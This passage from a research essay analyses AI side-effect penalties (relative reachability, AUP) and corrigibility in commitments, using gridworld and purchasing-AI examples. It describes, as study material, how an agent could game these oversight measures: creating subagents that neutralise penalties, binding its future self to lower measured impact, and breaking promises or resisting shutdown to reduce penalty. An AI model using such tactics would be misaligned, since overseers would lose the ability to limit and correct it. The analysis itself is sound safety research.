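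The commenter gave two reasons why a rollout would miss this. The auxiliary goal rewards only the agent for being on the red button, and the subagent never goes there. Designers could choose goals that count no matter who achieves them, including at least one that a subagent would be certain to achieve. The commenter's example was a goal satisfied in every state except the one before the subagent existed. The forecast stays in that state if the agent does nothing and leaves it if the agent creates a subagent, so creating one incurs a penalty.

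Armstrong objected that this requires identifying subagents in general, "a very tricky unsolved problem" and perhaps an unsolvable one. The commenter answered that designers need to identify only the starting state. That seems right, but the goal then barely distinguishes subagents from other lasting changes. Moving a cup and leaving it there also takes the world out of its starting state for good, so this goal would penalize moving the cup as heavily as handing the task to the machine.

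Armstrong also argued that rollouts turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that starts when the agent creates the subagent. The looser limit from the two-button world then applies. In the corridor, the subagent may not press the red button, but it may still learn to teleport.

A penalty for creating a subagent deters an agent only if it exceeds the penalty for doing the job without one, and an agent that works for itself can incur a new penalty at every step. The commenter accepted that delegating can therefore be a real advantage and mentioned the car on a winding road. With rollouts, the stepwise baseline can penalize the driver for every turn of the wheel, because the alternative each time is a crash. If the road has 40 bends and the penalty at each is 0.05, driving incurs a total penalty of 2. A driver who can hand the wheel to an independent machine in a single step will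 prefer to do so unless that step incurs more than 2. The commenter called this a general problem with rollouts that needs fixing.

### Gaining power and losing it

With the inaction baseline, the result depends on whether the penalty applies to gains or losses. To show this, Armstrong reverses the sign of the penalty and changes the gridworld. The robot now starts 15 moves from the red button, so its attainable utility for that goal is 0.95¹⁵, or about 0.46. It incurs a penalty if that value falls. The parts for the second robot include no legs, so the first must give up its own legs.

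If the second robot is independent, the first is stranded and its attainable utility drops to zero, for a penalty of 0.46. The second robot could keep that utility above zero for a while by heading for the red button itself, but the button gives its reward only once, and after that the first robot's attainable utility is permanently zero. The first robot can avoid the penalty by keeping the second obedient, because it can then still order the second robot onto the red button, even though it never does.

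An increase-only penalty thus encourages an agent to give up control of its subagents, and a decrease-only penalty encourages it to keep control if it has handed over something it needs. Armstrong summarizes which penalties a subagent can neutralize:

| What the penalty measures | Stepwise inaction baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the world (twenty billion questions) | Neutralized | Not neutralized |
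| Losses in the agent's abilities (standard RR) | Neutralized | Not neutralized |
| Gains in the agent's abilities | Neutralized | Mostly neutralized |

AUP as published penalizes both gains and losses in the agent's attainable utilities, so a subagent would have to keep them from rising or falling. Armstrong thinks an AUP agent could "probably" create such a subagent, which would mostly neutralize the penalty.

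The "probably" matters because each additional auxiliary goal adds conditions that the subagent must satisfy, and these examples have only one such goal. Armstrong expects the problem in larger worlds because a human found ways around the penalty in small ones, and a more capable agent would have many more actions to choose from. The agent also doesn't need to bring the penalty to zero, since almost anything useful incurs some penalty. It only has to find a plan with a lower one. This is plausible for a very capable agent, but the evidence consists of worked examples and proofs under stated assumptions, without any tests on trained agents.

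Armstrong concludes that subagents undermine the spirit of AUP much more than that of RR. AUP was meant to limit an agent's power, and a subagent mostly defeats that purpose. RR was meant to keep the agent powerful enough to reach many states, and a subagent doesn't let the agent become weaker than RR allows. A commenter pointed out that, formally, both penalties have the same trouble with excess power. RR looks better because preventing excess power was never its purpose.

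Naiff and Goel's argument makes RR's advantage look even smaller. A subagent can undermine RR indirectly by allowing the agent to gain power, and a powerful enough agent can have a large impact while keeping its own options open. For instance, if the agent could rebuild any house in a day, knocking down a street would make hardly any state less reachable.

RR's protection also depends on the inaction baseline. Choosing that baseline to control subagents would make it much harder for the agent to keep money in escrow while a slow supplier worked.

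### Who answers for the machine?

Turner welcomed the first example and called the problem the main open challenge in impact measurement. In the comments on *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, Turner wrote that the agent can make the formal measure of its power stop tracking its actual power. But Turner saw this as a flaw in a design choice, because researchers ought to be able to define an agent's power cleanly, unlike human values, which are hard to specify at all.

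A commenter on the fuller post concluded instead that the penalty fails because it doesn't distinguish between humans and subagents. The commenter considered dropping the comparison with doing nothing, but thought this would give the agent a reason to stop people from becoming too good at the auxiliary goals. As an analogy, the commenter described two parents, Alice and Bob, whose son Carl walks around and breaks a vase. Whether the parents are responsible depends on Carl's age and many other details, and the commenter expected that a measure robust enough for the real world would have to include some of them.

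Turner disagreed, replying that simple measures had already worked in complex environments and that responsibility is "a red herring in impact measurement". This reply has some merit. Naiff and Goel note that an agent could persuade a human to act for it instead of building a machine. A rule that excused the agent for whatever humans chose to do would then miss the harm.

But responsibility is harder to leave out when the AI makes binding commitments. After the AI orders the valves, the supplier may hire a night shift. After the AI launches the purchasing program, the program may take out a loan. The manufacturer would certainly hold its AI responsible for the loan, but hardly for the night shift. Under the stepwise baseline, both count as things that happened while the AI was doing nothing.

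*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) gives rules for dividing responsibility, though for a different problem, in which several agents' combined actions cause a side effect that none would cause alone. A central monitor calculates the joint penalty and compares it with the lowest penalty possible if a given agent had changed only the features under its own control. An agent already doing its best gets less of the blame.

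This requires a list of the agents and what each controls. The rule also wouldn't catch the first robot. Once the second robot is independent, the first has no control over it, so the rule would treat the first as already doing its best. To assign blame correctly, the monitor would have to look back to the moment when the first robot gave up control.

Another dispute concerns how much freedom the subagent has. To keep the agent's penalty low, the subagent has to promise to offset changes in what the agent could attain. Flo, who summarized the argument for the *Alignment Newsletter*, thought this was a serious constraint because, for example, the agent should incur a large penalty for creating a subagent that would irreversibly weaken it. Armstrong replied that the subagent has the same goal as the agent, the task reward minus the penalty, but the penalty still refers only to the first agent's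 abilities. The subagent can therefore become arbitrarily powerful and then help or hinder the first agent just enough to keep the penalty low. Armstrong later concluded that the promise might not need to bind the subagent beyond its first action.

That conclusion fits the stepwise baseline, where nothing that happens after the subagent is created affects the penalty as long as the agent stays idle. Flo's view is stronger for the inaction baseline, because the subagent must keep offsetting changes for as long as the comparison continues.

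In either case, the subagent gives up little under the promise, because the promise mostly concerns what would happen if the agent began to pursue an auxiliary goal, which it doesn't intend to do. The promise resembles the unused entry in the farm AI's rule for the pasture, an entry that RR and AUP penalized very little. Here, though, AUP's penalty depends on the unused entry, because attainable utility measures how well the agent would do under a plan it won't follow.

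### Attempts at repair

None of the repairs proposed since then solves the problem in general. In the same month as Armstrong's posts, Turner suggested replacing the auxiliary goals with the agent's own task and penalizing only gains in the agent's ability to perform it. A subagent could still keep the measured ability down, but this would hinder the agent at its own task. On the Correction gridworld, an agent with the new penalty left the off-switch alone whenever λ was above 0.125, whereas model-free AUP needed a λ above 1.

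Armstrong found that an agent could still create a subagent without a penalty, because the new formula also compares each action with a single step of inaction. The agent could then stay idle and avoid all later penalties, as before. Turner published this objection along with the proposal and largely agreed with Armstrong's diagnosis that an agent can undermine AUP if it can place arbitrary restrictions on its own future actions, with or without a subagent. No other improvement had fixed the problem, and Turner took this as some evidence, though not strong evidence, that it was harder than the rest. Commenters separately objected that the new penalty gives up much of what AUP was for, because an agent that preserves only its ability to do its own task has no reason to spare a vase that the task doesn't involve.

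Naiff and Goel restated Armstrong's result in 2023 and reported no fix. They observed that measures based on facts about the world do not depend on whether the agent or a subagent causes a change. According to Armstrong's table, this helps only with the inaction baseline, and somebody still has to choose the facts.

Nayebi instead restricts which subagents an agent may create. Creating one is an explicit action called "spawn", which gives the subagent the creator's five scores. Without this rule, the creator's low-impact score wouldn't be enough. It uses a stepwise baseline and measures effects only one step ahead, so it doesn't penalize a subagent's later effects while the creator is idle. But a subagent with the same scores incurs penalties for its own actions, so the creator gains nothing by delegating to it.

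The protection covers only machines that the designers have classified as spawned agents. A brine tank connected to a gate sensor would probably not qualify, and neither would a person the agent had talked into helping. Designers cannot solve this by inspecting every machine, because Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Designers can check efficiently only for a limited number of steps.

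A subagent that inherits these scores also cannot be the kind of delegate Schelling had in mind, because it waits for approval and shuts down on request. Even if the purchasing AI could not recall it, the manager could stop it before it paid, and the supplier would know this when deciding whether to retool.

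## Posting a bond with an outside enforcer

A bond can reassure a supplier who trusts the purchasing AI but doubts the manager who gives it orders. The AI deposits $40,000 of the manufacturer's money with an outside enforcer, such as a court, an arbiter or a smart contract. If the manager later orders the AI to drop the valve order, the manufacturer forfeits the deposit and the enforcer compensates the supplier from it. If the order goes through, the manufacturer gets the money back. A bond differs from escrow because the deposit isn't payment for the valves. The enforcer also existed before the AI dealt with it, unlike a subagent.

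The manager's override still works. The AI will shut down or cancel the order if the manager tells it to. But cancelling now costs $40,000, so the manager has lost the option to change course for free. If the deposit comes from a reserve that the AI never draws on, the AI can still do every task it could do before.

How much this matters depends on the size of the bond. Suppose the supplier would lose $40,000 on retooling if the deal collapsed. A $40,000 bond would cover that loss and still let the manager cancel for a good reason. If the valves turned out to have the wrong thread and buying them would waste $60,000, the manager would do better to forfeit the bond. With a $500,000 bond, the manager would accept the useless valves instead. A good side-effect penalty would treat these two bonds very differently.

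### One option in a hundred

The numbers in this example are inventions for illustration, and the results follow from the published definitions of RR and AUP.

Suppose AUP uses nine auxiliary goals drawn from the AI's own work, such as ordering bolts, booking freight and paying invoices on time. None of these goals involves the reserve, so the AI can achieve each one exactly as well after posting the bond as after a no-op. The penalty is therefore zero for any value of λ and a bond of any size.

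AUP does penalize the bond if the supplier's offer lapses today and one of the nine goals is to obtain valves. Suppose that after a no-op the AI can attain 1 for each of the other eight goals and 0 for the valve goal, and that posting the bond raises the valve goal to 1. The penalty is then λ/8, or 0.08 at Turner and colleagues' default λ. But this penalty is for getting the valves, and the manager's lost option still adds nothing to it.

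Suppose the world has 100 states, and in one of them the manufacturer has dropped the order and kept all its money. Posting the bond makes that state unreachable without affecting the reachability of the other 99, so RR without discounting is 0.01. Suppose the AI also carelessly deletes some old stationery templates. Thirty states that differ only in the company's letterhead become unreachable, and RR for the deletion is 0.30.

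If the deal is worth 1, the agent posts the bond whenever β is below 100. Raising β to 100 would deter the agent, but the penalty for the letterheads would then be 30, and the agent would refuse any job worth less than 1 that destroyed even one template. The free exit has little weight because RR averages it with 99 other states.

Even 0.01 may be too high, because it assumes the AI could have dropped the order by itself. If only the manager can drop it, and the AI's model assigns a 5 percent chance to that happening, the free exit had a reachability of only 0.05 to begin with, and RR is 0.0005.

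But RR becomes 0.5 if the states include the freedom to leave without paying as a separate yes-or-no fact, because losing that freedom then counts like breaking the first vase. The same bond can therefore look trivial or drastic depending on a modeling choice that designers probably made without thinking about bonds.

Inaction rollouts don't help, for the same reason as with the brine tank. In a forecast where the manager never orders the AI to break the deal, the supplier delivers and the deposit comes back. The forecast would include a forfeit if the contract treated the AI's inaction as a breach, for instance by requiring the AI to arrange collection of the valves.

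### Telling the penalty what matters

Krakovna and colleagues' suggestion of weighting the states can reverse the ranking of the bond and the letterheads. With weights wₓ that add up to 1, the penalty is

weighted RR = Σₓ wₓ · max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Suppose designers give half the total weight to the free exit and spread the rest evenly over the other 99 states. The bond then scores 0.50 and the letterheads 0.15. The bond scores higher than the letterheads only if the designers give the free exit more than thirty times the weight of an ordinary state.

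They can do this only if they know about the free exit. The next deal might take away the manager's right to buy from a competitor or to publish a test result, and that option will count as only one state among a hundred until somebody gives it more weight. Learning the weights from human feedback helps only if the people giving feedback have thought about the option. A manager who has never needed to cancel an order may have no feedback to give about cancelling.

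With β above 2, the weighted penalty also makes an agent refuse every bond for a deal worth 1, including the $40,000 bond that the manager would gladly post. To allow that bond but block the $500,000 one, designers would need separate states for exits at different prices, each with its own weight.

AUP's auxiliary goals could include instructions that the principal might give later, such as "cancel the order and keep all the money". If we add this instruction to the nine tasks, and the AI could attain 1 for all ten after a no-op, the bond reduces the new one to 0, for a penalty of 0.1λ. That would stop a deal worth 1 only if λ exceeded 10. Adding many more instructions to try to include every important one would reduce the weight of each one further.

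Random goals do even worse. With the same very patient agent and random state values as in the escrow example, the free exit is the best state for only one goal in a hundred, and the second-best state for that goal is nearly as good, so the average penalty is 0.0001λ.

| Penalty | Posting the bond | Deleting the letterheads |
|---|---|---|
| RR, equal weights (multiple of β) | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| RR, half the weight on the free exit (multiple of β) | 0.50 | 0.15 |
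| AUP, nine of the AI's own tasks (multiple of λ) | 0 | 0 |
| AUP, the same tasks plus the later instruction (multiple of λ) | 0.10 | 0 |
| AUP, random goals (multiple of λ) | 0.0001 | 0.0042 |

Random goals were enough in Turner and colleagues' gridworlds because a crate stuck in a corner gets in the way of many goals at once. But a well-drafted bond removes only one option.

Both repairs work once someone has listed the options that matter. But a designer who can write that list could instead tell the AI to ask before giving up any option on it, which would be simpler and would let the manager approve the good bonds.

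### Trusting the AI and trusting its owner

The supplier could ask a third party to examine the AI instead of demanding a deposit. Leskelä considers a central arbitrator, a system with far more computing power than the agents it examines. Several agents could build it together so that none of them could secretly bias it. Agents that disagree about what the rules should be might still accept it, because it would only verify whether an agent meant to keep a commitment and would not punish anyone.

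The arbitrator might use more computing power than the deals it made possible would be worth. Leskelä points out that no human could look at a snapshot of a salamander's brain and predict what the animal will do next, so superior intelligence may not be enough to read another mind. The arbitrator would probably have to rely partly on an agent's history and on small inconsistencies in its behavior.

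Even a perfect arbitrator wouldn't remove the supplier's doubt about the manager, because a corrigible AI will cancel the order when told to, even if it sincerely intended to complete it.

A commenter raised this problem in the discussion of *Corrigibility*, a 2017 essay that uses the term very broadly to describe an AI that helps people correct their mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing, acquire resources, and keep effective control of those resources. The commenter had hoped that AIs would cooperate better than humans because they can be more transparent. But if humans control the resources and can override any commitment, an AI cannot trust another AI more than it trusts that AI's user. The commenter asked whether corrigibility was therefore incompatible with better cooperation through AI.

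One respondent accepted part of this. An AI that enforces a treaty between two parties cannot be corrigible by either of them, which the respondent called a big reason why such an AI seems "a bit scary". The AI could be kept correctable by making it answer to a judiciary. Even a judiciary too slow and expensive to enforce the treaty itself could still correct the enforcer. Someone would then have to design the judiciary, and the respondent acknowledged that doing so raises the same questions.

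The manufacturer and its supplier already have courts, and choosing a court or a smart contract as the enforcer affects whether anyone can correct a mistaken forfeit. *Bot Contracts* (2020), a law review article, compares a smart contract to a car's remote control. Pressing the button again may lock the doors, but it doesn't change the fact that they unlocked. If the manager cancelled the valve order by mistake and withdrew the cancellation a minute later, a smart contract could already have taken the deposit, while a judge could at least hear what had happened.

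The discussion also offers a way around the original dilemma by treating binding agreements and delegation to an AI as separate problems. If people can bind themselves by any means, they can do so first and then delegate the work to a corrigible AI. With a bond, for example, the manufacturer puts up the deposit and an entirely obedient AI places the order. The manager can stop the AI at any moment, and the supplier relies on the deposit, so it doesn't need an AI that disobeys the manager.

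A bond works well for valves, but it doesn't fulfill the commenter's hope, because it makes no use of an AI's transparency. The deposit must also be larger than what the manager could gain by backing out. If that gain were $100,000, the manager would still profit after forfeiting $40,000. Rival states may have no outside enforcer that both would trust with a large enough deposit.

The separation also assumes that the people did the binding. If the AI posts the bond on its own initiative, the manager may not learn about the $40,000 until they try to cancel. RR and AUP give the same penalty whoever did the binding.

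### Shared overrides and agents that refuse

One proposed answer is to require joint consent for overrides, as discussed under escrow. Its proponent argued that the important part of corrigibility is the ability to correct catastrophic errors. Joint consent preserves that ability when an error hurts everyone. For example, if an enforcing AI started seizing deposits at random, the manufacturer and the supplier would both want to stop it.

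The manager can still veto changes the supplier wants but can no longer make changes alone. The restriction tightens as more parties sign. If nine others must agree, and each would independently agree 90 percent of the time, the manager gets the override only 39 percent of the time. In the 100-state world, RR for such an agreement would be about 0.006.

Another possibility is to let any one party switch off the AI and require joint consent only for new instructions. This works when an agreement requires the AI not to do something, such as attack a rival's power grid, because switching the AI off doesn't break the agreement. But if the AI must deliver or pay something, a party that wants to break the agreement can do so by switching it off.

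*Treaty-Following AI*, an article on international law, proposes that states make commitments through their own AI agents, without a separate enforcing machine. The agents would carry out a state's instructions loyally but refuse any action that violated a designated treaty. This could reduce the need for intrusive monitoring. Today, other countries might have to check compliance by watching how a state instructs its AI systems, which could expose that state's secrets.

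The state would still choose its agents' goals and direct them in everything the treaty left open. It would also remain responsible for them, because the article recommends that international law attribute their actions to the state that deploys them. But it would give up the power to make these agents break the treaty, whereas a state that had only posted a bond could still break the treaty by forfeiting the money.

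An agent could follow a treaty's words and still exploit a loophole, so it matters a lot who interprets the treaty. The article considers having agents apply the ordinary rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, or giving each treaty special rules and its own arbitral body. The second option again requires a judiciary and raises the question of who designs it. The article's case depends on solving these legal problems and several technical and political ones.

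A refusal built into one agent doesn't prevent its owner from using another. This also matters for law-following AI, the broader idea the article builds on, in which an agent obeys its principal unless that would mean breaking the law. In one example from writing on this idea, companies X and Y agree to share the profits from advanced AI if both take safety precautions. X worries that Y's AI will create a subagent that secretly earns money and mails checks directly to Y's shareholders, so that X can't claim its share.

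To prevent this, both companies promise that every sufficiently advanced agent they train, use, deploy or benefit from will follow the law, and a neutral third party inspects the agents. The companies also instruct these agents to treat themselves as bound by the agreement, because contract law might not bind them otherwise. Each company can still give any lawful instruction that fits the agreement, but it gives up the freedom to run an advanced AI without these limits, which is a far larger concession than a $40,000 deposit.

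Making the law the limit also gives legislators some of the principal's control. In the discussion of the tax story, a commenter thought corrigibility with an exception for lawbreaking seemed reasonable at first, but worried that it might give lawmakers too much power. The commenter also imagined users convincing an AI that it was in another country, which would be harmful where the laws are useful but helpful under an authoritarian regime.

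RR and AUP could miss these refusals. Both formulas assume the best available policy, even one that the agent would never follow. Suppose the purchasing AI modifies itself so that it will refuse any order to cancel the valves, and no one else can cancel them. The manager has lost the paid exit as well as the free one. But unless designers treat the refusal as removing the AI's option to cancel, both formulas still count cancelling as possible, and the penalty is zero. The $40,000 bond has an RR penalty of 0.01, even though it leaves the paid exit open.

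## Penalties that push an agent to break a commitment or to make one

An agent with a side-effect penalty tries both to do its task and to keep the penalty low. So besides discouraging some commitments, the penalty can give the agent a reason to break a promise it has already made, or to bind itself when nobody asked it to.

### The rescued vase

Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld called Vase to test whether agents undo their own work. A vase on a conveyor belt will fall off the end and break unless the agent removes it. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking the vase off, and should then stay put for the rest of the 20-step episode. An agent with an inaction baseline, which penalizes differences from what would have happened if the agent had never acted, may instead collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt. Researchers call this offsetting. The agent does it because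 the vase would have broken without its intervention, so leaving the vase intact adds to the penalty at every remaining step.

Over 20 runs with each penalty, agents with the inaction baseline behaved as follows:

| Penalty | Puts the vase back? |
|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | Yes |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | No |
| Decrease-only RR, discounted | Yes |
| Decrease-only RR, undiscounted | No |
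| Two-sided RR, with or without discounting | Yes |
| Decrease-only AUP, discounted | Sometimes |
| Two-sided AUP, discounted | Yes |

An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 out of 1, so the penalties caused the problem. These results use the best of the eight values of β tried, so lowering β didn't solve it.

Two of the penalties passed because they count only states the agent can no longer reach at all. The agent could put the vase back at any time, so rescuing it incurred no penalty and left nothing to offset. With discounting, the few steps needed to return to the baseline count as a small loss. A two-sided penalty also counts the rescue itself. Krakovna and colleagues suspect that AUP's result was mixed because the learning process did not converge.

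### Paid for a promise

An AI that sells a promise it can withdraw is in much the same position as the agent with the vase. Suppose a customer offers the manufacturer's AI a fee, worth 1 in task reward, to keep a lathe free for 20 days. The offer expires tonight. The AI gets the fee on signing and can cancel on any later day without returning it.

We can apply RR to a world with five states: the promise is in force, the lathe is idle with no promise, or the lathe is doing one of three other jobs. When the lathe is idle, the AI can start any job in one step. While the promise is in force, the AI has to cancel it first, which takes an extra step. We leave the fee out of the states. In the inaction baseline, the AI never signed and the lathe is idle.

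With γ = 0.99, the promise makes the idle state and the three jobs each about 0.01 less reachable, so the decrease-only relative reachability (RR) penalty is 0.008 for each day the promise lasts. Two-sided RR also penalizes the promise as a gain in reachability, because the baseline can no longer reach it once the offer has lapsed, and this raises the daily penalty to 0.208.

The AI already has its fee, so keeping the promise brings it only these daily penalties. Cancelling returns the lathe to the baseline and ends them, so the AI cancels on the second day, however small β is. Without discounting, the decrease-only penalty is zero and the AI has no reason to cancel, but the two-sided penalty is still 0.2 a day. This matches the pattern in the Vase results.

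The two-sided penalty also makes the AI prefer promises it will break. With β at 1, a promise it couldn't cancel would incur a penalty of at least 4 over the 20 days, so the AI would refuse to make it. The cancellable promise incurs a penalty of 0.21 for a single day and leaves a profit of 0.79, so the AI takes money from a customer who trusts it to keep its word.

Under the decrease-only penalty, a cancellation charge of more than 0.15β in task reward would make the AI keep its commitment. The customer would need this protection even though nobody at the manufacturer would gain from cancelling.

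Another remedy is to change when the reward arrives. In later work, Krakovna proposed rewarding the agent in every state where the task remains done, so that the agent would lose reward by undoing it. For example, the customer could pay 0.05 a day for 20 days instead of 1 on signing. The AI would then keep the promise if β was below 6.3 under the decrease-only penalty, or below 0.24 under the two-sided one.

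Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give three objections to this proposal. First, a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore the harm done by staying in the rewarded state. Second, many tasks have no single state that counts as done. Third, an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to avoid being shut down. The third objection is a particular problem for commitments, because a manager who told the AI to stop, or to cancel the promise, would cut off its reward.

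Krakovna has also suggested restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a reward, for tasks where rewards are rare. In the lathe example, the restarted baseline would include the promise. The AI would then receive no penalty for keeping it, and a penalty of 0.2β on each remaining day for cancelling. This depends on the fee arriving after the AI has signed. If the customer paid first, the restarted baseline would not include the promise.

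### Promises that take work to keep

The stepwise inaction baseline removes the incentive to break the promise without changing the reward. On the second day, doing nothing means keeping the promise, so the promise exists in both the actual world and the baseline, and the penalty is zero. The agent left the rescued vase alone under every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues tested with this baseline.

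In the lathe example, the stepwise baseline even discourages cancelling. The AI can't get the promise back once the offer has lapsed, so cancelling incurs a penalty of 0.2β under decrease-only RR. An inaction rollout would reduce the penalty to about 0.035β, because the promise expires in less than three weeks anyway.

But the AI keeps this promise by doing nothing. If it had promised to deliver a batch of parts instead, an inaction rollout from the moment of signing would forecast a breach, because the rollout assumes that the AI never acts again. Lindner and colleagues illustrate the general problem with the example of an agent that jumps but cannot plan its landing in the rollout. They suggest forecasting with a different policy, such as the one the agent is following.

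Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI incurs a penalty of 0.3β at signing for the forecast breach. Delivering the parts later would add 0.1β because it changes the world in some other way. On delivery day, the stepwise baseline is a world in which the AI does nothing and breaks its word. A breach then adds no penalty, since it was already penalized at signing, while delivery still adds 0.1β. The total penalty is 0.4β for keeping the promise and 0.3β for breaking it. If the customer has already paid, the AI does better by not delivering.

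Krakovna gives a similar example in which a car accelerates toward its destination and, if it takes no further action, will run a red light and hit a pedestrian. With a stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. Once the car is moving, the collision is the default outcome, so the agent gets no further penalty for letting it happen and may well be penalized for braking. An inaction baseline that assumes the agent did nothing from the start would give it a reason to brake.

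So an agent should sometimes undo the effects of its own actions. Lindner and colleagues say this depends on the effect's role in the task. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again, because the open door was only a means to the task. An agent that rescues a vase should leave it intact, because the intact vase is a consequence of completing the task. Existing baselines either remove both kinds of offsetting or allow both, and Lindner and colleagues called the problem unsolved.

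They propose using a causal graph of the environment, so that the baseline would stop the agent from interfering with the effects of reaching its goal but let it offset everything else. This works for the vase but gives the wrong answer for the lathe. If the AI's goal is to earn the fee, the promise is a cause of reaching that goal, not an effect. It therefore counts as a means, like the open door, and the AI is free to cancel it. Designers would have to define the task as serving the customer for the graph to protect the promise.

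### The robot that cannot turn

A penalty can also give an agent a reason to bind itself. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* concludes that an agent can evade a penalty on its potential actions by "adding restrictions to its own future actions", even without a subagent.

Armstrong returns to the two-button gridworld, where the short corridor to the blue button passes the red one. This time the robot disables its own ability to turn while walking. It can then go straight down the corridor to the blue button without ever becoming better at reaching the red one.

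The robot's attainable utility for the red-button goal starts at γ⁸, or 0.66 as before, and falls to zero once the robot can't turn. An increase-only penalty for this change is zero. A decrease-only or two-sided penalty is the full 0.66, applied once with the stepwise baseline and at every step with the inaction baseline.

This robot has evaded the penalty, but it has also done what the designers wanted, because it really can't reach the red button. A subtler restriction is more worrying. Suppose the corridor is straight and the red button lies just off it. The robot fits a steering lock that opens seven moves after a request. Anywhere on the way there, it could ask for the lock to open, keep walking or wait, and turn onto the button on the eighth move. Its attainable utility stays at γ⁸ throughout. With the inaction baseline, the penalties when the robot is one move from the red button are:

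| Robot | Increase-only | Decrease-only | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to turn | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Unable to turn | 0 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Lock that opens after seven moves | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An increase-only penalty therefore rewards even crude self-binding. A decrease-only penalty punishes any restriction that removes a measured ability, and gives the robot no reason to adopt one, because moving closer to the red button incurs no penalty anyway. A two-sided penalty punishes crude restrictions and rewards those that leave the measured ability at its starting level. Armstrong gives the everyday example of a person who must keep the amount of cash they could have at a fixed level. They can spend or drop the banknotes and keep a bank card.

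Some of these incentives are useful. Suppose the purchasing AI needs signing authority over the company account, which would double its attainable utility for each of its nine auxiliary tasks. Under Turner and colleagues' scaling, accepting the authority incurs a penalty of λ. If the AI combines its acceptance with an instruction to the bank to pass only the valve payment, none of the nine values changes and the penalty is zero. Most managers would welcome that commitment. One commenter on Armstrong's work similarly noted that designers may want an agent to give up general power and gain only the narrow kind its task needs.

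The danger comes from restrictions that apply only in situations that will never arise, like the promises that keep a subagent's creator free of penalties. In Turner's version, a machine watches the agent and limits its ability only if the agent starts pursuing the auxiliary goal. In Armstrong's most extreme case, the original agent is sealed inside a second one, which has promised to obey it in circumstances that will never occur.

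Both cases depend on how the penalty calculation detects that the agent has bound itself. Another commenter noted that something the agent does has to signal that its options have changed. If a signal is enough, the agent could make a broader promise never to take any action with more than the minimum penalty. If the calculation treated this promise as binding, it would drop all the high-penalty actions from its list, and the penalty would disappear. The promise should therefore be treated as Schelling's house seller should treat an announced limit, and count only if something enforces it.

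### Why an agent would bind its later self

Armstrong calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would give up reward now to limit what it can choose later. Armstrong makes an exception for strategic situations like that of Schelling's buyer, who pays for a restriction to influence the seller. An agent alone in a gridworld has nobody to influence, and if it will give up reward to restrict itself, its environment can take reward from it and give nothing in return.

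In Armstrong's example, a robot stands seven moves from a red button that defines the AUP penalty, with the stepwise inaction baseline. It earns r for reaching a blue button, and the red button is worth p to the auxiliary goal. The direct route takes 8 moves and passes within three moves of the red button. A detour takes 46 moves and leads as far as 30 moves away. Every step toward or away from the red button changes the robot's attainable utility, and the changes add up to

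direct route: 2p(γ³ − γ⁷)

detour: 2p(γ⁷ − γ³⁰)

Now suppose the robot can, without using a turn, block itself from moving south for the next n turns. The red button lies three squares south of the direct route, so the robot would then need at least n + 3 turns to reach it. Blocking itself incurs a one-time penalty of p(γ⁷ − γⁿ⁺³). The robot can then walk the direct route without further penalty, because while the block lasts, its position hardly affects how soon it could reach the red button.

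Armstrong sets n above 30 and concludes that blocking beats both routes. With a block that long, the conclusion holds only if γ is about 0.9 or lower. But by our calculation, a block of 12 turns is enough to cover the walk. In the table, we use γ = 0.95, r = p = 1 and a penalty weight of 1, and like Armstrong, we discount the reward but not the penalties.

| Plan | Reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
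| Direct route | 0.663 | 0.318 | 0.345 |
| Detour | 0.094 | 0.967 | −0.873 |
| Block for 31 turns, then direct route | 0.663 | 0.524 | 0.140 |
| Block for 12 turns, then direct route | 0.663 | 0.235 | 0.428 |

For any γ between 0 and 1, the shorter block beats the unrestricted direct route by pγ³(1 − u)²(2 + u), where u = γ⁴. Armstrong's conclusion therefore stands, though the robot has to choose the length of its block carefully.

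People usually bind their later selves to avoid a temptation, as when someone gives a friend the key to the drinks cabinet, but this robot has no temptation to avoid. As Armstrong notes, it would never go south anyway, because the red button gives it no reward. The penalty on the later steps depends on what the robot could do at those steps, so the robot reduces its total penalty by removing an option it was never going to use.

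Armstrong first presented this as a flaw of the stepwise baseline, but he showed in the same post that the inaction and starting-state baselines have it too. With those baselines, the robot gains if it can ensure it never gets within seven moves of the red button. In a follow-up, Armstrong traced the problem to the measure of deviation. RR and AUP both measure what the agent could achieve with its best possible policy, so the result changes when the agent restricts its own actions. A penalty computed without searching over the agent's policies gives the agent no such reason to restrict itself.

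The impact score in Nayebi's design may avoid the problem because it measures changes in the expected value of the state itself, which blocking a turn need not affect. It would lose this protection if designers chose auxiliary functions that measure what the agent can attain.

Whether the inconsistency is real depends partly on how designers describe the restriction. If they treat "can't go south" as a fact about the robot's state, the penalty is an ordinary function of states and the robot counts as consistent, because it has moved to a state where going south does nothing. Armstrong accepts this and considers the difference notational, since the robot behaves the same way under both descriptions.

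### Turner's proposals for very capable agents

Turner redesigned the penalty in response to the watching machine. The new version, meant for agents far more capable than people, uses the agent's own task as its only auxiliary goal and counts only gains.

Turner also made two other changes. The penalty ignores reward that the agent receives immediately, so that it applies to growth in ability and not to success. And its scale is now the amount that the agent would lose by pausing for one step, so that the penalty doesn't fade away when an already powerful agent makes small gains. The result is

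penalty = λ · max(V(after a) − V(after no-op), 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, no-op))

where V is the most task reward that the agent can expect from a state, and Q(s, no-op) is the most it can expect if it first does nothing for one step. If the bottom line is zero, doing nothing is already the best choice and the agent does nothing.

In the escrow example, this formula doesn't count the loss of purchases A and B, because they aren't the task. With γ at 0.99, locking the money brings the agent one step closer to its reward and incurs a penalty of λ/γ, or 1.01λ. Any other step along the agent's best route would incur the same penalty if it brought no immediate reward. If the seller needs 30 steps for the job, the agent refuses a deal worth 1 when λ is above 0.73, whereas under the original AUP the limit was 1.11. Similarly, a $500,000 bond is penalized no more than a $40,000 bond that secures the same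 order.

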